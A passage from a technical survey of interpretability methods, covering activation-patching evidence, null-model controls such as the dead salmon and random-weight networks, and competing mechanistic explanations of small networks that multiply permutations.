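That last argument is the strongest. If a search would find a working direction whether or not the MLP takes part in the task, then finding one is little evidence that it does, because the likelihood ratio is close to one. Makelov and colleagues have the better case about how GPT-2 small normally chooses a name. Wu and colleagues are right that the direction in the MLP is a real property of the network, since it can be used to influence the model. In Craver's terms, the direction shows how the network could carry the signal, but showing that it actually does so takes more evidence. Makelov and colleagues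 recommend searching the running total, where no signal at that position can bypass the patch, and then tracing which components write to the direction and read from it.

### Moving a role to another prompt

A researcher may combine several kinds of evidence for a component's role. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four that often appear together:

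- **Necessity.** Removing the component damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability.** A simple classifier can read the task from the component's activation.
- **Reversal.** Putting the original activation back repairs the damage.
- **Transfer.** Moving the activation to a different prompt makes the model carry out the original prompt's computation there.

Quirke tested attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Qwen's heads for adding and subtracting times looked promising. Removing five of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on time problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. The selected heads also contained readable information about the task. Restoring the most important head's activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% for restoring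 it on the answer.

All of this fits the hypothesis that the head specifies addition, but it also fits the rival hypothesis that the head maintains some broader context the model needs for any such problem. To separate them, Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a matched subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which would suggest a successful transfer if the corresponding score had not risen by 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same computation. The activation had carried over something general about its prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

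None of the heads put through the transfer test gave a clean result. The tests covered only roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, so the failure can't be treated as a general law. It is also unclear whether the test could detect a transferable role, and if it couldn't, a negative result doesn't rule one out. Quirke checked this by transferring a known function vector. It raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer that Quirke trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention did override the prompt, but only in one of three training runs, the one that had developed a compact signal to move.

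The heads could still help with addition even if they don't carry an instruction that works elsewhere. A head's role can depend on what the rest of the network is doing, so a head that performs the role in its usual setting can still fail a transfer test. These results show that necessity, decodability and reversal are not enough to infer a portable computation.

### Validation and identification

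Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers regularly offer validation where they need identification. Validation shows that an intervention had the expected effect. Identification requires assumptions under which that effect could have come only from the proposed mechanism. For activation patching, Lin and Liu name three:

- The circuit includes all the causal routes to the behaviour.
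- The patch does not activate any parallel route.
- The measured quantity captures the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

Later work on GPT-2 small found that attention heads omitted from the circuit account for many of the model's errors, that a patch along one direction can take effect through a normally inactive pathway, and that the average logit difference does not show which sentences the circuit gets wrong.

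Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics, where researchers expect a causal claim to come with its assumptions. They propose that a paper state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They respond to the objection that such sections would become boilerplate by saying that reviewers should look for real assumptions and possible refutations. They don't require a particular theory of causation, and they would exempt papers that make only descriptive claims.

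Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods. None had a section on its identifying assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation measure as causal support, and three did so in part. They chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

Some of their descriptions of earlier work are also wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit has 26. They place an early Anthropic study of sparse autoencoders in GPT-2, but it used a small one-layer model. They list Makelov and colleagues among those who assumed that the patched direction was the sole cause of the effect, but that paper set out to challenge this assumption. They also record no test by Wang and colleagues that could have refuted the claim, but the completeness check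 could have, and the circuit failed its hardest version. The dedicated sections are still absent, but these mistakes make the finer judgements less reliable.

A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Two people coded these papers independently, but Lin and Liu gave them only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. The coders agreed poorly on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. The count of zero sections is more consistent, but it is weak evidence because coders who see only an abstract would probably report no such section even if every paper had one. The evidence that papers lack these sections therefore comes almost entirely from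 the first ten papers, where the coder searched the main text.

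## Controls for explanations produced by the method itself

When Makelov and colleagues replaced an MLP's weights with random numbers, their search still found a direction in the MLP that could change the model's answer. This suggests that a method might return something plausible whatever the network contains, a rival explanation that critics can raise against almost any interpretability finding. Researchers can test this explanation by running the method on a null model, a system they know lacks the claimed mechanism.

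### The dead salmon

The best-known null model is the dead salmon in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner recorded a signal related to blood flow in each voxel, a small block of the brain. For every voxel, the researchers tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods.

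The analysis found an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller cluster in its spinal column. A voxel counted as active if p was below 0.001, a threshold that noise passes one time in a thousand. But a typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so noise alone would make about 130 of them look active. Requiring several active voxels side by side doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring voxels have similar noise.

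Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false positives. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an overall threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000004 per voxel. This is too strict for brain scans, where neighbouring voxels are not independent. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive in the whole scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Neither correction left any active voxels, whether the limit was 5% or 25%. All the major software packages offered such corrections, yet 67 of the 260 brain-imaging studies they checked in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had not used one.

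### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, reports a similar result from a neural network. The researchers gave 300 film-review sentences to a BERT model with random weights and looked for correlations between the model's activations and whether each sentence was positive or negative. Some had p-values below 0.05. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. The probe recognised sentiment better than chance, even though the network was untrained.

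Correcting for multiple comparisons removes weak correlations like these. It doesn't help when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error.** Another random seed, data set or setting would have produced a different explanation. Uncorrected multiple comparisons also belong here.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as might happen if researchers allowed only linear features and the network used something else.
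- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, researchers show that a probe can read a concept from the activations, then claim that the network computes it.

Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. Neither solves non-identifiability, because two incompatible explanations can both outperform every null model.

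The paper also makes the view of interpretability as statistical estimation more precise. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer certain questions about the network. Researchers choose the questions, the permitted explanations and a measure of error, D. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

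Circuit faithfulness is a special case in which the permitted explanations are subsets of the network's parts and D compares the circuit's output with the full model's. Researchers can only estimate the average from a sample of questions and inputs, so the paper recommends that they report their uncertainty and compare the result with null models. This recommendation doesn't apply to exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

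### A test against random networks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe's success shows that BERT has learned to represent sentiment. The test has four steps:

1. Train a probe on one layer of the trained network and record its accuracy on sentences it has not seen.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones and repeat the whole procedure. Do this for B random networks.
3. Count the random networks on which the probe did at least as well as on the trained one. Call this number k.
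4. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If the probe does as well on 7 of 100 random networks, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. If it does as well on none of them, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Adding one to both the count and the total keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, even with few random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran this test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. The probe did far better than random guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but it didn't do significantly better on any layer than it did on the random networks. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence preserves a good deal of information about which words occurred, and words like "awful" reveal the sentiment. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that BERT has learned anything about sentiment.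 The result doesn't rule out such learning, and BERT's advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers.

In a second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers significantly beat the random networks. In a third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the null model kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and randomised the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did somewhat better, and the final ones clearly beat the null model, so they do contribute something, but much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

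Testing every layer brings back the multiple comparisons problem from the dead salmon study. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004. With 100 random networks, p can't fall below 0.0099, however well the probe does, so a researcher would need at least 239 networks.

### Saliency maps

Computer vision researchers had used random networks as controls years earlier. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised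 more than 95% of the labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps however many layers the team randomised. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed both tests. Other methods gave mixed results. In maps from integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the classification and which counted against it. A person comparing the pictures could easily miss this change. An edge detector, which uses no network at all, also produced very similar pictures.

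*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. It trained different networks to classify different objects in images that contained more than one. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on these images, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. So a method can fail the original test partly because the images leave little room for its maps to differ.

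### What a probe learns by itself

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If the activations merely identify each word, a flexible probe can learn which part of speech usually goes with it. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these tags. They reasoned that the network could not have encoded arbitrary tags, so any success must be due to the probe. They defined

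selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers, and more selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, so a probe needs the context to label it correctly. In the control task, each word has only one tag, so the best strategy is to memorise it.

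*Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed another weakness. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, predicted 74.48% of the random tags correctly, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. This made the method look like the least selective in the paper, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random tags, when activations that identify words also contribute to it.

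In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Memorising arbitrary tags takes many bits, so this measure penalises it without a separate control task.

A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among activations from the same position. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random success above a random failure.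 All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to show that the activations encode the property. Even when they do, the network may never use the information.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including one that replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance, and another that replaced every weight except the trained embeddings. As a further control, they ran the trained model on noise, with a new random vector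 each time a token occurred.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features. It then judged whether the words marked in a set of texts fitted the label. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained version had a larger advantage in smaller models.

Features from random networks mostly responded to a single token, even in late layers, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. One feature from layer 20 of a fully random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its label described people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

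### What a positive result on a random network shows

A random network's activations have real structure because its inputs do. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the values of many possible features, nearly all of them zero, and D contains a direction for each feature. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so a sparse autoencoder may still be able to recover z. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random MLPs can preserve this kind of structure and may make activations sparser, but they did not determine which effect explains their main result.

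The network does carry information about the token that the "Stark" feature tracks, so the feature is not a false positive like the activity in the salmon. The label is wrong, and so is any claim that training created the feature. The noise control also shows that the method doesn't produce good scores from just anything. This leaves a narrower rival hypothesis, that a feature may score well because it tracks a token that even an untrained network would pass along. A high score is about equally likely under this hypothesis and under the hypothesis that the network learned the feature.

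Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks, and other measures suggest that autoencoders do find more in them. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. Those on the trained version scored only slightly higher on automatic labels but much higher on most other measures, including how well a few features can predict a concept. One measure of targeted edits favoured the random version. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found very little similarity between the features of a trained and a randomised Pythia-70m, and more between those of two autoencoders trained on the same trained model.

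### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another control is to randomise the autoencoder instead of the language model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used an autoencoder with random directions as a baseline and found that changing its features had no interpretable effect on the model's output, even in late layers.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised only part of the autoencoder and trained the rest. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction. The researchers froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. They report that on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders, with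 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

The match is closest for the baseline whose directions could move. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but the baseline could still learn a great deal. Under that limit a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it is learning, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely frozen directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in another type of autoencoder the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

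The result for predicting concepts is harder to dismiss. In one comparison, an autoencoder with completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. The test picks the best single feature for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. The salmon study had the same problem, because some of its many voxels appeared active by chance.

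Korznikov and colleagues also ran a control with a known answer. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that generated the data.

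### Random circuits

For circuits, the natural comparison is with other parts of the same trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits. Two came from compiled networks like those Miller and colleagues used, so the true circuit was known. The other four were the indirect object circuit and circuits for continuing repeated text, choosing a later year and completing Python documentation.

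The paper's three strictest tests check whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other, whether what remains after removing the circuit carries no information about the full model's performance, and whether every connection in the circuit matters more than a randomly added one.

| Circuit | Equivalent to the model | Nothing relevant left after removal | No unnecessary connections |
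|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated text (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the data fail to show a difference. A test with little statistical power would therefore pass almost any circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

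Shi and colleagues' easier tests compare each circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. They conclude that the published circuits are "far from being random subnetworks", although removing about 20% of the indirect object circuit's connections, or half of the later-year circuit's, reduced faithfulness only a little.

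Comparing the effects of removing circuits was less informative. For the indirect object and later-year tasks, replacing all of the model's activations with those from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. A large effect from removing a circuit can therefore be partly due to the replacement values.

### Choosing a null model

Each null model preserves some properties of the original system and destroys others, and a comparison tests only for what it destroys.

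| Null model | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its inputs | Could the probe fit arbitrary labels equally well? |
| Random tag for each word | Word identity | How much can the probe memorise? |
| All weights random | Architecture and the words in the text | Did training matter? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the embeddings encode | Do the layers add anything? |
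| New noise for each token | The trained weights | Does the method need structured input? |
| Partly frozen autoencoder | The trained network | Did the autoencoder need to learn its features? |
| Random circuits | The trained network | Is this circuit better than an arbitrary one? |

Shi and colleagues compare a circuit with random circuits from the same trained network, so their comparison can't show that training created a mechanism. To find out which layers matter, researchers can randomise one block of layers at a time, because randomising the whole network changes every layer at once.

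*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations, which mixes the neurons together but preserves all distances and angles. This is a good control for a claim that individual neurons have special meanings. For a claim that some direction encodes a concept, the comparison has a likelihood ratio of one, because an unregularised linear probe would do equally well before and after the rotation.

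## Three explanations of one network that multiplies permutations

Explanations that beat every null model can still conflict. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied small networks trained to combine two permutations and described three different mechanisms. The task has so few possible inputs that researchers can run the network on all of them, so the disagreement could not be due to missing data.

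### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items. Let *x* swap the items in places 1 and 2, and let *y* swap the items in places 1 and 3. The product *xy* means doing *y* and then *x*. It moves the item in place 1 to place 3, the item in place 2 to place 1, and the item in place 3 to place 2. Doing *x* first gives a different result. Three items have six permutations, which form a group called S3. Five items have 120, which form S5, and there are 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply.

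A subgroup is a smaller collection of permutations in which the product of any two members is also a member. In S3, the two permutations that leave the item in place 3 where it is form a subgroup. Multiplying both of them by a fixed permutation gives a coset. Multiplying on one side sorts the six permutations into three cosets by where they send the item in place 3, and multiplying on the other side sorts them by which item they move to place 3. In larger groups, too, the cosets of a subgroup divide the permutations into classes of equal size. The even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, also form a subgroup, and its two cosets are the even and the odd permutations.

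A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Another representation uses matrices that reorder the coordinates of a vector. These matrices don't change a vector whose coordinates are all equal, and removing that direction leaves the standard representation, which has one fewer dimension. For S3, the standard representation consists of the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. A representation is irreducible if it can't be broken down into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations: the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation; the sign; two with four dimensions (the standard one and its product with the sign); two with five; and one with six.

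The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. For a matrix that reorders coordinates, the trace counts the coordinates that stay in place, so it is largest for the permutation that moves nothing.

### The network

The network has one hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons. Each neuron *i* has a number *l* for every possible left permutation, a number *r* for every right one and an output weight *u* for every possible answer. Apart from a constant added to each answer's score in some versions, the whole computation is

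score of *z* = sum over *i* of *u*ᵢ(*z*) × ReLU( *l*ᵢ(*x*) + *r*ᵢ(*y*) )

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The teams trained such networks on 40% of the pairs. Like the networks that learned modular addition, these grokked, and they ended up multiplying almost perfectly.

### First explanation: the network multiplies matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock algorithm for modular addition, which two of them had helped to discover. Rotations of a circle are a representation of addition modulo a number, so they proposed that a network could do the same with the representations of any finite group:

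1. Turn the inputs *a* and *b* into their matrices, ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*). The Greek letter rho, ρ, stands for a representation.
2. Multiply the matrices in the hidden layer to get ρ(*ab*).
3. Give each candidate *c* the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*.

If *c* is the right answer, *c*⁻¹ undoes *ab*, and the trace reaches its maximum. With the sign representation alone, half of the candidates would tie for the maximum, but with the standard representation only the right answer reaches it.

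They supported this account with four lines of evidence from one network trained on S5. First, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.767 with the traces for the standard representation, 0.509 with those for the sign representation and zero with all others. Together, the two sets of traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using them in place of the real scores reduced the loss by 70%.

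Chughtai and colleagues also found that combinations of matrix entries from those two representations made up almost all of the input weights and 94% of the output weights. Of the neurons, 119 used the standard representation, seven used the sign and two were never active. The matrices for ρ(*ab*) could be extracted from the neurons' activity with almost no error. When the researchers removed the part of that activity corresponding to ρ(*ab*) in the standard representation, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that corresponded to ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) alone changed nothing.

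The evidence is weakest for the second step, where the network is supposed to multiply matrices. The paper shows how this works for signs. If *s* and *t* are each 1 or −1, then |*s* + *t*| − |*s* − *t*| = 2*st*, and four ReLU neurons are enough to compute the two absolute values. The paper suggests that larger matrices work in a similar way but does not show how.

Extracting ρ(*ab*) does not establish that the network multiplies matrices. The extraction first projected the activity onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(*ab*) and then changed the basis. Any set of neurons whose projections fill that space will yield the matrices exactly, whatever computation produced their activity. The result shows that the neurons carry the information, and the ablation shows that the network uses it, but a network could do both without multiplying matrices.

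### Second explanation: the network compares cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and saw the same concentration on a few representations. They then plotted the values that enter the ReLU and found that one neuron's values were nearly constant within each coset of a subgroup with 20 members. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could test every neuron against all of them. They did this for 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the permutations of six items. Cosets explained some of the variance in these values for more than 99.2% of the neurons, and practically all of it for the vast majority.

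Chughtai and colleagues had come close to this discovery. A two-dimensional plot of their network's input weights showed clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup with 12 members. But the subgroup differed from run to run, and the plotting method is partly random, so they left open whether the clusters meant anything.

A network could use cosets to solve the task with neurons that test, for example, whether *xy* sends the item in place 5 to place 1. The permutation *y* sends that item to some place, and *x* then brings an item from some place to place 1. If the two places are the same, the product sends 5 to 1. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron's left value is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place *x* takes the item from. Its right value is the negative of the number for the place *y* sends the item to, so the two values add up to zero exactly when the places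 match.

ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with all signs reversed is needed for those cases. If either neuron is active, the product certainly doesn't send 5 to 1, and the output weights raise the scores of candidate permutations that don't either. For S5, there are 25 such questions about whether the product sends one number to another, and their answers together identify one permutation.

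Stander and colleagues tested this account by removing all neurons that did not fit any subgroup. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. They then made four kinds of change that the coset account gave them reason to try:

- Exchanging the left and right input weights should ruin performance, because the two sides record different cosets.
- Reversing the signs on both sides should do no harm, since values that cancel still cancel. Reversing one side should be disastrous.
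- Noise with an average of +1 should do more damage than noise with an average of −1, because it lifts values at zero above the ReLU's threshold.
- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron would then be silent only on a match.

All four predictions came true. The last result was the most striking, because changing a trained network's arithmetic usually damages it. According to the paper's text, the loss fell by about half, but its table shows a drop from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, a factor of more than five million.

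### Sorting the evidence

Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits the coset account. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 is the number of items that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets would also produce scores that rise and fall with this number, so the correlation between scores and traces has a likelihood ratio near one.

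| Observation | Matrix multiplication | Coset comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the traces of a few representations | Expected | Expected |
| Removing the parts linked to those representations ruins performance | Expected | Expected |
| Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation | Fits naturally | Not explained |
| Neurons' values are constant within cosets | Not explained | Expected |
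| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights (average correlation 0.81) | Not explained | Expected |
| Loss falls when the absolute value replaces ReLU | Not explained | Expected |

Stander and colleagues could not replicate two of the earlier findings. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the input and output weights work as a table of representation matrices, or that the hidden layer multiplies such matrices.

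They also admitted that their own account left one feature of the trained networks unexplained. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several irreducible representations, but in these networks the values for the different cosets were arranged so that all but one representation cancelled out. Chughtai and colleagues' account doesn't explain what happens without ReLU, but that result doesn't contradict it either. They had not specified how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, so their account made no prediction about removing ReLU.

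### Third explanation: the network permutes a set of points

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made the next attempt in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). (Wilson Wu's team is not the one that replied to Makelov and colleagues.) They began with the finding that each neuron's weights are combinations of entries from one representation, and asked which combinations the network uses.

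The answer involves points that the representation moves around among themselves. In the standard representation of S3, each of the six matrices moves the corners of a triangle onto one another. For S4 the corners form a tetrahedron, and for S5 there are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The team calls such a collection a ρ-set. Each neuron is assigned two points from the set, *b* and *b*′, and all neurons in the circuit share one direction, *a*. The weights are, up to scaling:

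- left value: *b* · ρ(*x*)*a*
- right value: −*a* · ρ(*y*)*b*′
- output weight for *z*: −*b* · ρ(*z*)*b*′

The left value is the height, measured along *a*, of the point that *x* moves to *b*. The right value is minus the height of the point that *y* moves *b*′ to. If these are the same point, the values cancel and the neuron outputs zero. This is the coset comparison again, but the cosets' values are no longer arbitrary, because they have to be the heights of actual points. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, so the five points require 25 neurons.

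In the S3 case, adding up the neurons gives every candidate the same constant minus a penalty. Suppose places 1, 2 and 3 correspond to corners with heights 1, 0 and −1, and *x* and *y* are the same as in the earlier example. After *y*, items 1, 2 and 3 are in places 3, 2 and 1, at heights −1, 0 and 1. One candidate is that nothing moves overall. For *x* to produce that result, the items would need to be in places 2, 1 and 3 after *y*, at heights 0, 1 and −1. The needed heights minus the actual ones are 1, 1 and −2. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. For the right answer, the needed heights equal the actual ones, so the penalty is 0. The other four candidates get penalties of 1 or 2.

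The same sums explain why the absolute value helps. The differences always add up to zero, so the positive ones and the negative ones have the same total size. Counting both doubles every penalty, so the candidate above would get 4 instead of 2. If the network already ranks the right answer first, this doubles the gap between its score and the others, which roughly squares the loss when the loss is very small.

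Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input values have this form exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams had observed, a single representation and constancy on cosets. So for one set of input values, the new account is equivalent to the two earlier observations combined. But it also describes how a neuron's input weights determine its output weights and how different neurons fit together. And it replaces the plain trace with a different weighted sum of the matrix entries, which may account for some of the 15% of variance that the traces missed.

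The account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to favor simple representations, but the 50 networks they trained on S5 learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign, although both have four dimensions. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the product, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The six-dimensional representation, which no network learned, needs 400.

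The ranking of representations by ρ-set size matches their ranking by frequency. The team derived the circuit from the weights and not from these frequencies, so the match is additional evidence for it. The match is only rough, because three representations that need 36, 100 and 144 neurons appeared about equally often. The last needs more neurons than the layer has, so any network that learned it must have used an incomplete circuit.

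### Compact proofs

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about the network's accuracy. They wrote a program that takes the weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a percentage that the network's true accuracy is guaranteed to reach. A false explanation can make this guarantee useless but can never make it too high. Checking all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation has to earn its place by making the proof shorter. The method works as follows:

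1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong one.
3. Use the differences between the real and idealised weights to calculate the most by which the real network's margin could fall short.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this possible shortfall. The real network must get all of these right.

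For example, if the margin is 10 and the shortfall can be at most 7, the right answer still wins by at least 3. If the shortfall could be 12, the proof fails for that pair, even though the network may well get the pair right.

Understanding the network saves time in the second step. In an idealised ρ-set network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for every pair and a single run is enough to find it. With *m* neurons and a group of *n* elements, the whole proof takes time proportional to *mn*², compared with *mn*³ for checking every pair.

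Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S5:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for about half. When the team inspected the networks, they found 45 that departed from the account in one of two ways. In some, the direction *a* differed between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Judging by the averages, these 45 contributed almost nothing to the total.

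The 0.75 seconds does not include the time spent finding the explanation. The most fragile step was sorting the neurons' vectors into points, so the team ran the search several times per network and kept the version with the best guarantee. Picking the best of several attempts does not exaggerate the result, as it would in an ordinary statistical test, because every guarantee is valid no matter how the team found the explanation.

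The team selected the 55 networks by looking for departures from the account after seeing which guarantees had failed. The 91.7% therefore describes how well the proof works where the account holds, not how often the account will hold in a new set of networks.

### Weak support from successful interventions

Stander and colleagues wrote that they became confident in their explanation only after the four kinds of intervention. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the trivial one and the whole group, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. The networks therefore serve as a null model for the interventions. Both columns show averages over 128 networks.

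| Change | S5: accuracy (loss) | Addition modulo 53: accuracy (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% (1.97 × 10⁻⁶) | 99.55% (0.071) |
| Exchange left and right input weights | 1% (4.76) | 3.85% (4.15) |
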